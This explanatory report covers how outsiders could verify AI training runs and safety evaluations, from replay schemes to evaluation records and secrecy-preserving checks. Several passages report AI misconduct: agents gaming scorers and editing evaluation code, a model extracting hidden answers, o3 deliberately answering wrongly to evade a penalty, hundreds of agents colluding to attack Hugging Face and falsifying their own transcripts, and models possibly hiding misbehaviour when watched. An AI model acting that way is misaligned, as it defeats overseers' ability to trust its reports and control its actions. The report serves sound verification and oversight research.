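AI chips divide each large sum among thousands of small tasks that run at the same time. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that different types of chip divide the work differently, and that memory delays can change the order of the additions. Software settings can make one type of chip repeat its own results, but results from two different types still diverge. The resulting models may be equally accurate overall but give very different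 answers to individual questions. *Hawkeye* (2026) adds that even the same hardware can produce different numbers if it schedules its low-level work differently.

The verifier therefore can't simply compare hashes of the two checkpoints, because a difference of one digit would make an honestly reported segment fail. The two sides have to remove the differences or agree on how large a difference to accept.

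### Removing the differences

Srivastava and colleagues remove differences between chips' results by having the trainer calculate with more digits than the finished model needs and round after each operation. Most of these differences affect only the last few digits, so rounding erases them. This doesn't work for values close to a rounding boundary. If one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 on the first and 3 on the second. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

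The tests used three types of Nvidia chip and two models, an image model with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Every pairing of chips produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

They call their scheme "optimistic" because the auditor repeats the whole run only if the client suspects something. If the auditor's final hash differs from the trainer's, the two compare hashes from the midpoint of the run, then from the midpoint of the half where the disagreement began, and so on until they find the first disputed segment. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only that segment.

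The rounding log is the main obstacle at larger scale. For GPT-2, the compressed log took up 18 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, a run on 15 trillion tokens would need more than 500 petabytes, and a frontier model has far more intermediate results to log than GPT-2. Almost all of this data goes unused, since the auditor corrected only about 20 values per step, but nobody can yet predict which values will need correcting. A dishonest trainer could also choose its rounding to favour one of several possible models, although Srivastava and colleagues think it could not plant a specific backdoor this way. They leave training across many chips to future work.

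*OPEN-1B* (2026) instead fixes the order of every operation in the run, including the sums that combine results from different machines. An auditor can then recompute each chip's share in turn and reproduce the result exactly, without owning an equally large cluster. The fixed-order method took 1.13 times as long as Nvidia's standard software to combine results on two machines, and 1.59 times as long on four. With hashing switched on, four machines trained at 83% of the speed that perfect scaling from one machine would give. If each machine holds eight chips, the example run needs 2,000 machines, so these figures are weak evidence of how much the method would slow a run of that size.

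Exact replay is possible on larger models if both sides control the software closely. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps, bit for bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Requiring a replay to match the original run in every bit also helps verifiers because even a short undeclared text in the chosen segment will almost certainly show up. A developer hiding such text can then rely only on the chance that the verifier picks other segments.

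### Accepting small differences

Allowing a tolerance lets the developer use its normal software, but small deviations may go undetected. In *SciCheck*, the verifier sets the tolerance by training a model honestly, re-running segments of that training, and adding a margin to the largest error it finds.

*OVIG* sets the limit with replays on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. It also compares gradients instead of weights. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change a batch of data would make to each weight. At the end of a replayed segment, the verifier calculates two gradients on the same batch, one from its own weights and one from the developer's. It then sorts the differences by size and checks the whole range against the limits found in honest runs, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights.

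The researchers tested this with trainers that left out a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, calculated with fewer digits than declared or altered the data. *OVIG* detected every case in the segments it replayed. They also tested trainers that knew all the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as far as the check allowed. None of these attempts succeeded against *OVIG*. Every attempt succeeded against a check in the style of proof-of-learning, which used a single distance between weights, on a 4-billion-parameter model with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Against the researchers' version of Choi and colleagues' memorisation test, 86% succeeded.

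*OVIG* does better in these comparisons, but its developers designed both the attack and their versions of the rival checks. Changes too small to exceed the gradient limits pass, and the work doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's state. The developers also warn that limits set for one model and type of hardware may not suit a very different setup.

*OVIG* needs much less computation and storage than a full rounding log. It adds 14.3% to the computation when a committee of five replays 5% of a run. The rounding-log method adds 4.75 times as much computation and needs about 1,150 times the storage, by *OVIG*'s own accounting.

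The tolerance must also be loose enough for honest developers to pass many checks in a row. When the researchers reused limits across different settings, the method wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average and 1.1% in the worst case. If the errors are independent, a verifier that replays 300 segments would wrongly flag an honest developer about 15% of the time at the average rate and 96% at the worst-case rate. After a failed replay, the verifier should therefore first replay the segment again, preferably on the type of chip the developer used.

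### Checking updates as they happen

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the checking into the training run, so that researchers can trust one another's results without repeating expensive experiments. A program runs beside the training code and produces a certificate that anyone can check later with little computation.

For each update, the program records a hash of the data, a hash of the optimiser's state, and short sketches of the weights before and after the update. To make a sketch, it multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table of numbers and hashes the result. The sketch after one update must match the sketch before the next, so a trainer that swaps the weights between updates breaks the sequence. Liu and Sharma prove that any change that leaves the sketch intact must alter more than a few weights. The program also signs the records and links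 them in a hash chain.

A false update could still produce sketches that look honest, so the program picks about 1% of updates at random and replays them on the spot. The replays alone have about a 95% chance of catching a trainer that tampers with 300 updates, but only about a 1% chance if it tampers with one.

Liu and Sharma inserted, removed and substituted training data at various rates. By checking 1% of updates, they detected nearly all attacks that earlier research suggests are large enough to poison a model. Unlike the memorisation test, their method also reliably caught hidden additions. But they spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes random checks more likely to find them. In a separate test, they tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model without changing the sketch, and the sketch revealed every attempt shown in their plots.

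The tests covered models from 100 million to about 2 billion parameters. For the 2.02-billion-parameter model on two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This is a modest overhead for checking every link in the chain, and the verifier doesn't need its own cluster.

The weak point is the program that signs the records, because it runs on the trainer's machine and the trainer controls the code, memory and storage around it. In the theoretical design, a cryptographic proof shows that the program ran correctly. To make the system fast enough, Liu and Sharma instead scramble the program and hide its signing key inside. They explicitly assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour, copy its code out or modify it without invalidating the certificate.

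That may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, where cheating brings little reward. But a state with skilled engineers, full access to the machine and months to study the program might be able to extract the key and sign an invented history. The sketches and replays would then offer no protection, because the same program reports their results. An outside replay from committed checkpoints takes more computation but doesn't depend on software in the developer's hands.

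### The distance to frontier scale

| Work | Largest model tested | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters | Fine-tuning with exact replay on different chips |
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion | Memorisation in published checkpoints; their own training runs used 124 million |
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion | The cost of certifying a pre-training run on two chips |
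| *OVIG* | 4 billion | Fine-tuning of about 25 million of the weights, and about 1 billion in one test |
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion | Exact replay of LoRA fine-tuning |

Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, is about 30 times the size of the largest model in the table. At six operations per parameter per token, Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and Llama 3's took nearly six million times as many.

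Some of this gap may be easy to close. The sampling odds don't depend on the size of the model, and memorisation grew clearer as models got larger. It is less certain that the engineering will scale, because a run on 16,000 chips involves far more communication between machines, and more failures and restarts, than a run on two.

The verifier would also need a lot of hardware. One segment of the example run takes 16,000 chips about 94 minutes, or 25,000 chip-hours. To replay a tenth of the segments during the 65-day run, the verifier would need about 1,600 chips at a site where the developer is willing to send its weights. Replaying 1% would take 160 chips, but the chance of catching at least one of 10 false segments in 1,000 would fall to about 10%.

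Choi and colleagues suggest a way for the verifier to replay less of the training. It could ask the developer to repeat a chosen segment on the developer's own cluster, saving checkpoints much closer together, and then replay only some of the shorter pieces. If the original segment was false, at least one of the pieces must be false too. But there may be only one, and the verifier may miss it because it checks only a sample.

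Reinforcement learning is a harder problem than size. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to it, because they derive their seed from the complete dataset, which doesn't exist in advance when the model generates its own training material. A verifier could still treat the stored answers and scores as data and replay the updates. To confirm that the model wrote those answers, the verifier would have to generate them again, and one small numerical difference can change a word and then everything after it. None of the tests in the table covers this stage of training.

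## What can evaluation records show about a model's safety?

Replaying part of a training run can show how a developer made a model, but not whether the model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers run safety tests to find out, and they usually publish the results as a few totals. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it was permitted to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

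Those two percentages alone don't show how many attempts each model had or what counted as going too far. The number of attempts matters a lot when there are no failures. If Astra had 50 attempts and stayed within bounds in all of them, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A thousand clean attempts would lower that limit to about 0.3%.

### One model, several scores

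A score also depends on decisions that a summary leaves out. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it detected cheating.

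| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

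A verifier with only the figure of 11.3 hours would know none of this. With the full record, it could calculate all three figures and use the one that suits its question. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a company that wants to know whether the model will do the work it is given. A verifier worried about hacking might instead count the same attempts as evidence of some hacking skill, because the model got into hidden files.

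The harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions, can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another, both published on the same day. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

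The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, "max" and "high". At "max", Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on the other, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap between the headline scores. Across effort settings, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness but never fell below 96.7% on the other.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Both scores were accurate, but the comparison was misleading because GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. A developer that wants to look impressive has a reason to choose the stronger harness. In a test of dangerous abilities, it has a reason to choose a weaker one, which would produce a reassuring score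 even if every entry in the record were true.

### What the record has to contain

An outsider should be able to repeat the scoring from the record without asking the developer anything. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into everything the model receives before it acts, the steps it takes, and its final answer with the grading. A verifier also needs items that a log of a single test does not contain.

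| Item | What the developer records | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, and the settings for generating text | The results may come from a different model |
| Instructions | Every task, and the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task) | Conflicting instructions can look like a lack of ability |
| Tools and harness | Code and version of everything connected to the model | A missing or broken tool can look like a lack of ability |
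| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps, time and cost | A model that runs out of tokens can look weak |
| Attempts | Number of attempts at each task, and the rule for combining them | One success in ten may count as a pass or a failure |
| Outputs | Every answer, action, tool result and piece of written reasoning | Nobody can tell how the model reached its answer |
| Grading | The grader's code, and its instructions, input and decision for each task | Nobody can tell a wrong answer from a wrong mark |
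| Other tests | Every evaluation the developer started, including those it abandoned or did not report | The developer can choose which results to show |

The number of attempts is easy to overlook, but the same model can appear to fail most of the time or succeed most of the time depending on it. A model with a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts.

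Even an honest developer may struggle to put the record together. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a model's instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the harness and partly from the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the model saw.

### Re-scoring and searching for cheating

Re-scoring takes the least computation of any check. The verifier runs the grading code on the stored outputs and compares the results with the reported scores, without running the evaluated model. The verifier can then change a scoring rule, as METR did with cheating, and see how much the scores change. If the grader is a language model, it may score the same output differently the second time, so the verifier should also read some of the original grading decisions.

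The errors this finds can be large. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and an overly strict marking rule in another benchmark that led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. They also studied a benchmark in which agents deal with airline customers. Errors and ambiguities in its tasks had caused it to understate by nearly 50% how often leading agents could succeed in all of five attempts.

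When an evaluation tests for a dangerous ability, a score that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high. Refusals are a common cause of misleadingly low scores, since a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens usually gets the same zero as a model that doesn't know the answer. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had used the answer-submission tool to refuse about 30% of its tasks. A verifier that saw only the pass rate would have mistaken those refusals for inability, even though a little extra training might remove them.

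Other flaws make a score too high. Agents have found answers in blog posts, copied a solution from a project's saved history and changed the evaluation code to report success. Sometimes the harness's developers cause the error. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents on several benchmarks, reports that an official agent for TAU-bench had actual test items among the examples in its prompt. The team discovered this only after evaluating the agent, when it analysed the logs.

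Nobody can read all of these logs. A single task can take up to a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words, which would take one person about 25 working years to read. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) therefore used language models to scan the transcripts for cases where the model being tested had access to the answers, broken tools, tasks that could be solved by guessing, and unclear answer formats. Human reviewers rated each problem from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that changed the result). The scanners found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a random manual check would probably have missed. They also missed some problems, and their accuracy varied considerably between benchmarks.

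Mohl and colleagues calculate how many clean transcripts would rule out a flaw that affects 5% of transcripts. They assume that a human reviewer spots 80% of flaws, so each transcript has a 4% chance of revealing one. The chance that 75 transcripts all reveal nothing is then 0.96<sup>75</sup>, or just under 5%. A scanner that spots only half of the flaws would need about 120 clean transcripts.

A few hundred transcripts would be enough to check whether a benchmark works, but not to rule out rare dangerous behaviour. If a model behaves harmfully in one attempt in a thousand, human reviewers with the same accuracy would need to read about 3,700 transcripts to have a 95% chance of noticing it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that searches for rare incidents accept more false alarms so that they miss fewer incidents, since people can check a few alarms by hand.

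Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. An answer without any working is a warning sign of this, and the verifier can look for that question in the opened training batches.

### Repeating a random sample

Re-scoring cannot expose outputs that the developer invented, so somebody has to run the model again to detect them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier repeat some of a developer's self-reported evaluations and check whether the results match.

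A model's output is usually partly random, so the verifier should compare rates instead of exact answers. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave harmful help on 2% of prompts, and the verifier repeats 100 prompts chosen at random. The verifier could agree to investigate if six or more answers are harmful. If the true rate was 2%, this would happen less than 2% of the time, but if it was 10%, it would happen about 94% of the time. Detecting a smaller understatement takes far more prompts, with more than 3,000 needed to distinguish a true rate of 3% from a reported 2% with similar confidence.

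Tests of agents are harder to repeat, because a website may have changed since the first attempt and a long task may take days. Storing a copy of the test environment solves part of this problem. The verifier can also repeat fewer of the long tasks and read more of their transcripts instead.

### Fixing the test plan in advance

A developer can get under a safety limit by running a test several times and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose a model's true score on a test of weapons knowledge is 20%, and chance moves the score on each run by about four points. The lowest of ten runs will be around 14% on average. If the rules require extra safeguards above 15%, the developer can probably avoid them by reporting only that run.

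To prevent this, the developer can commit to a test plan before testing starts. The plan would list the tests, the harness, the budget, the number of runs, the treatment of cheating and refusals, and the score that triggers safeguards. Afterwards, the verifier would open the plan and ask for a result for every test in it. The developer would have to explain any missing results and any tests it ran but hadn't planned.

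The plan can still turn out to be poor. METR followed its standard method of counting cheating as failure and got a figure it did not trust. Developers should therefore be free to depart from a plan if they report the planned result next to the new one and explain why they changed it. The plan still prevents them from choosing the most flattering rule after seeing the scores and leaving the others unreported.

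A developer could also run the tests in secret and then write a plan that suits the results. Tests take so little computation compared with training that the unrecorded chip time would be hard to notice. Committing to the plan before the final checkpoint exists would make this harder, although the developer could still practise on earlier checkpoints. The verifier could also hold back some test questions until the developer has committed to the final weights, so the developer could not rehearse those questions or train on them.

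### Which model gave the answers?

All these checks depend on the outputs having come from the model in question. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which receives prompts and returns answers but does not by itself show which weights produced them. Matching hashes are not enough either, because the verifier also needs to know that the tested weights produced the recorded outputs and that the same weights are being used to serve customers.

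The most practical check today is to send the recorded prompts to the product that customers use. If the answers differ much from the recorded ones, something has changed, which may be the weights, the system prompt or a filter that blocks certain answers. A dishonest developer could recognise the test prompts and send them to the model that passed, so the verifier should mix in new prompts and send them from ordinary accounts.

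If the verifier can run the committed weights somewhere secure, it can check a recorded answer more directly by feeding it into the model one token at a time and measuring the probability the model assigns to each next token, rather than generating the answer again. An answer from a very different model should contain many more unlikely tokens than one from the committed model. Two versions of the same model will be harder to tell apart.

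Cryptographers are working on proofs that need neither a second run nor trust in the provider. A complete proof checks every step of the calculation, which is extremely slow. One such system takes around 15 minutes to prove a single result from a model with 13 billion parameters. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check only a small random part. Inference is the use of a finished model to produce an answer, and during inference each unit in the network calculates a value from the units in the layer before:

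value of a unit = φ(sum of weight × value, over all the units that feed into it)

where φ is a fixed function. The check works as follows.

1. The developer commits to the model's weights beforehand. When the model answers a prompt, the developer also commits to the value of every unit.
2. The verifier picks a unit in the last layer at random. The developer opens its value, the values of the units that feed into it, and the weights between them.
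3. The verifier repeats that one calculation and sees whether it matches.
4. The verifier picks one of the units that feed into the first, and carries on in this way until it reaches the prompt, which it already knows.

Following a path from the answer back to the prompt always includes the later layers, which are often the only ones where two different models show a clear discrepancy. Checking single units anywhere in the network is simpler but doesn't work well, because a check in an early layer would often pass even though the models differ.

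Preparing such a proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes. Anchuri and colleagues tested the method on a small image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The check caught every substitution between models with very different behaviour, and several attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. A verifier can repeat the check on many answers. Even if each check had only a 10% chance of catching a substitute, 30 checks would catch it about 96% of the time.

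The guarantee covers only substitutes that behave substantially differently from the declared model. A version given a little extra training to remove its refusals might be similar enough to pass, and a safety verifier would want to catch it. The openings also reveal some of the model's weights and internal values. Anchuri and colleagues expect that they could add secrecy, but this would make the method somewhat slower.

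An attested evaluation instead uses a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a chip, to sign a hash of the model's code and weights. The verifier can then compare this hash with the one from the chips that serve customers. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this problem mostly solved in principle and expected practical versions to take one to four years. But Nvidia's protected mode for the H100 then worked on only one chip at a time. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would need at least ten H100s just to hold its weights at two bytes each.

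Requiring the released model to be identical to the tested one may also be too strict, since developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof history of versions, which could show that the released model descends from the tested one with only a few changes. An agreement could then require new tests once the changes pass a certain size, although size is only a crude measure of danger.

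### The August 2026 investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when some of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days on site at OpenAI working out what the agents had done, though almost everything they learned came from records.

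According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a "message board" that the agents had improvised in a shared software store. METR could also question nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI provided free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

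The records were enough to reconstruct the main events, which no pass rate would have revealed. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked for any task. They went on because they expected the scorer to look for cheating in their transcripts. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn more about the scorer.

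The investigators also found a good way to test whether their records were complete. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported the limits of this set, OpenAI ran a simple search for every ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the message board, and gave them 1,196. They then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. An evaluation verifier could use this method wherever two systems log the same events, such as by tracing random entries in a server's log to the transcripts that should contain them.

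There was much the investigators could not examine. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls a research prototype not intended for release. OpenAI had shut the model down and encrypted it after the incident, so the investigators could not question it or test how it would behave in a different situation. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their agreement covered only 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using similar message boards during training since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded how training had produced this behaviour and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

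Some of the agents had also altered their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false tool results. The alterations that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A cryptographic commitment does not protect against this, because the developer would unknowingly hash the false entries. The logging therefore has to happen on a machine that the model under test cannot access.

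The investigators had too little time to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran the other 5% or so of the agents. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A verifier with a similar mass of records should also have a model from at least one other developer read them, and should have people read a random sample.

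### Weak effort, test awareness and the wrong test

Even a complete, unaltered record from the right model may not show everything the model can do. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it takes skill, time and money. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores until it let the model keep its reasoning and compress long conversations. OpenAI had good reason to look for those settings, but a developer testing for a dangerous ability has much less reason to look, and its record would contain nothing false if it stopped early.

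Evaluation records let a verifier spot weak attempts to draw out a model's abilities, such as a small token budget, a missing tool or a single attempt at each task, and ask for a new test with better settings. But the verifier can only ask for techniques that somebody has already discovered. Scher and Thiergart want developers to prove that their tests would reveal a model's abilities even if the developer or the model were holding back, but they suspect this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

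A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high score on physics questions would lead to a penalty, and that it should therefore answer some incorrectly. The answers alone would have looked like ignorance, but the written reasoning showed the plan. This is a strong argument for including written reasoning in the record, although it helps only as long as models write such thoughts down.

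METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch this, it could probably catch something worse. But METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A clean evaluation record could come from a safe model or from one that hides its misbehaviour well. METR thinks that telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

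A verifier can find some evidence of whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. It can compare attempts where the model mentions being tested with attempts where it doesn't, or compare test results with records of ordinary use. If the model behaves well only when it mentions a test, the overall score is misleading. If there is no difference, the model may be behaving consistently, or it may be recognising tests without mentioning them.

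Finally, the test may not measure the danger that matters. OpenAI's figure of 0% for Astra came from a test it designed after the Hugging Face attack to measure whether models exceed their permission on difficult tasks. The figure is little evidence about other dangers, such as help with weapons. ExploitGym was supposed to measure how well a single agent could exploit a software flaw. By its designers' estimate, 30 to 40% of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, so even that score needs careful interpretation. Its pass rate did not capture hundreds of agents working together against an outside company, which the people who ran the benchmark had not set out to test.

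## Can records be checked without revealing trade secrets?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outside investigators read more than a thousand complete transcripts on terms they had agreed together. A developer risks much more if it must open its records to a competitor's auditor or a rival government, because the files it needs to prove good conduct also show how to build the model.

A data manifest reveals the mixture of code, mathematics and web text, which a developer may have found only through expensive experiments. The training settings would save a competitor further experiments. Developers also often treat a model's architecture as highly sensitive, according to Baker and colleagues. Software versions and fault reports could help an attacker find weaknesses in the cluster. Evaluation records can also help attackers, since the transcript of a successful hacking test is a worked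 example of an attack. The verifier has secrets to protect too, because a developer that sees the test questions in advance can train the model on them.

Even summaries can reveal sensitive information. Daley points out that a series of bare statements about chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can combine these with power consumption, satellite images and job advertisements, and can reanalyse the stored data years later with better software. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that when laboratories share AI systems, the timing of their jobs can reveal a research strategy even if the data and models stay confidential.

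### Access that reassures one side and exposes the other

Negotiators of a nuclear test ban faced this problem in 1963. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have settled doubts, but they would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

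*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why states agree to so few arms treaties when weapons cost so much. Ideally, an inspection would reveal only whether a state was complying, but real inspections also reveal things that an enemy could use in a war. If inspectors see too little, a state can cheat, and if they see too much, the inspected state may prefer to pay for an arms race. Sometimes no level of access is acceptable to both sides.

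How often this happens depends on the technology. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missiles in fixed silos with biological weapons. A silo is large and has one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. An AI data centre falls between the two because it is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same chips may serve customers, train a new model and analyse intelligence.

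*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that a treaty on superintelligence would have such large benefits that states would accept a high risk of exposing sensitive information. This argument depends on both governments seeing the danger the same way. Daley notes that a state which expects a lasting advantage from being first has no reason to join even a scheme for mutual warning.

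### How doubt leads to demands for more access

Daley adds that the problem can reinforce itself. A state that fears what a rival may infer from its records provides fewer of them. The rival is then less sure that the state is complying, and asks for more. Better analytical software may restore some of the rival's confidence, but it also makes it harder to tell what else the rival could learn, so the inspected state assumes the worst and becomes more reluctant to share records. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement less likely.

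In the earlier example, a training log has 35 unexplained days. To account for them, the verifier might ask how fast the chips ran. The developer might refuse, because competitors could use that figure to judge how good its engineering is. The verifier would then have more reason to suspect a second run, and might ask to see the machines.

Domestic politics can make this worse. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that science alone never settled how much certainty was enough. For example, a country could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions that made this look easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be in practice. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, with some critics presenting every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement is worthless.

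He argues from incentives and gives no measurements. Arms inspectors have also sometimes verified compliance without seeing secrets, as when New START's inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid the design.

Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls filterability. It should be technically and institutionally possible to separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. He wants a technical body to test how much each monitoring method leaks, including when a verifier asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. He says it "remains conjecture" whether any of this would hold against a hostile state. He hopes to slow the cycle of doubt and demands but does not expect to end it.

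Recent work on minimal disclosure measured and reduced information leakage in six bounded verification tasks. Success in those tasks doesn't establish that a whole monitoring regime would protect trade secrets from a state. No agreed safeguard can limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a separate project, measures leakage in three ways when a language model answers questions about private records. Two scores show how often the answers give away sensitive passages, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The first counts only exact wording. For the second, another language model judges whether an answer reveals the secret in a paraphrase, summary or translation. The third measure is how much an observer could learn from which records the system opened. An AI verifier would need all three measures if its software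 wrote explanations, because an explanation can reveal a dataset without naming it.

### A trusted cluster

Three technical methods could keep secrets separate from evidence, and they ask the verifier to trust different things.

| Method | Where the check runs | What the verifier has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted cluster | On machines that both sides accept | The building, the cabling and its own computer | Chips, inspections and guards |
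| Secure enclave | On protected chips, which may be the developer's | The chip's maker and the approved program | Hardware that can withstand a state |
| Zero-knowledge proof | On the developer's machines | The mathematics, and a witness to the original training | Computing the proof |

To use a trusted cluster, the developer and verifier first inspect the machines and agree on a checking program. The developer then brings in the records the verifier selected, and the program compares them with the earlier commitments. The program might count tokens, search the data for forbidden material or replay part of the training, but only a result in an agreed format leaves the building.

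*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes paired computers so that neither side would have to trust the other's chips. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of that proposal, describes an auditing computer that outputs only a signed verdict.

A computer could still leak the developer's secrets by hiding a message in the timing of its signals or in little-used parts of the labels that network equipment attaches to data. Checking hashes afterwards doesn't remove these channels, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a gateway that removes them as traffic passes through. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. The cluster used for replay would cost far more, since replaying a tenth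 of the example run while it was in progress would take about 1,600 chips.

Verdicts can also reveal trade secrets if the verifier can ask for enough of them. Suppose it can ask whether code makes up more than a given percentage of the training data. Seven well-chosen questions are enough to find the exact whole-number percentage. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions in advance and limit how many the verifier can add.

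If a check returns an unexplained "fail", the verifier cannot tell a software fault from a violation without seeing more information. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls for tests that identify typical false alarms and their causes before anyone relies on the system.

A trusted cluster can run almost any check, including checks nobody had thought of when training began. But the developer has to put its most valuable files on the cluster, where a single security failure could expose them.

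### A secure enclave

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a chip. The developer and the verifier read the checking program and record its hash. When the program starts, the chip signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded (attestation). The developer's system checks this statement before releasing the key to its encrypted records, and the verifier does the same with its secret test questions. The program decrypts both inside the enclave and sends out the agreed result.

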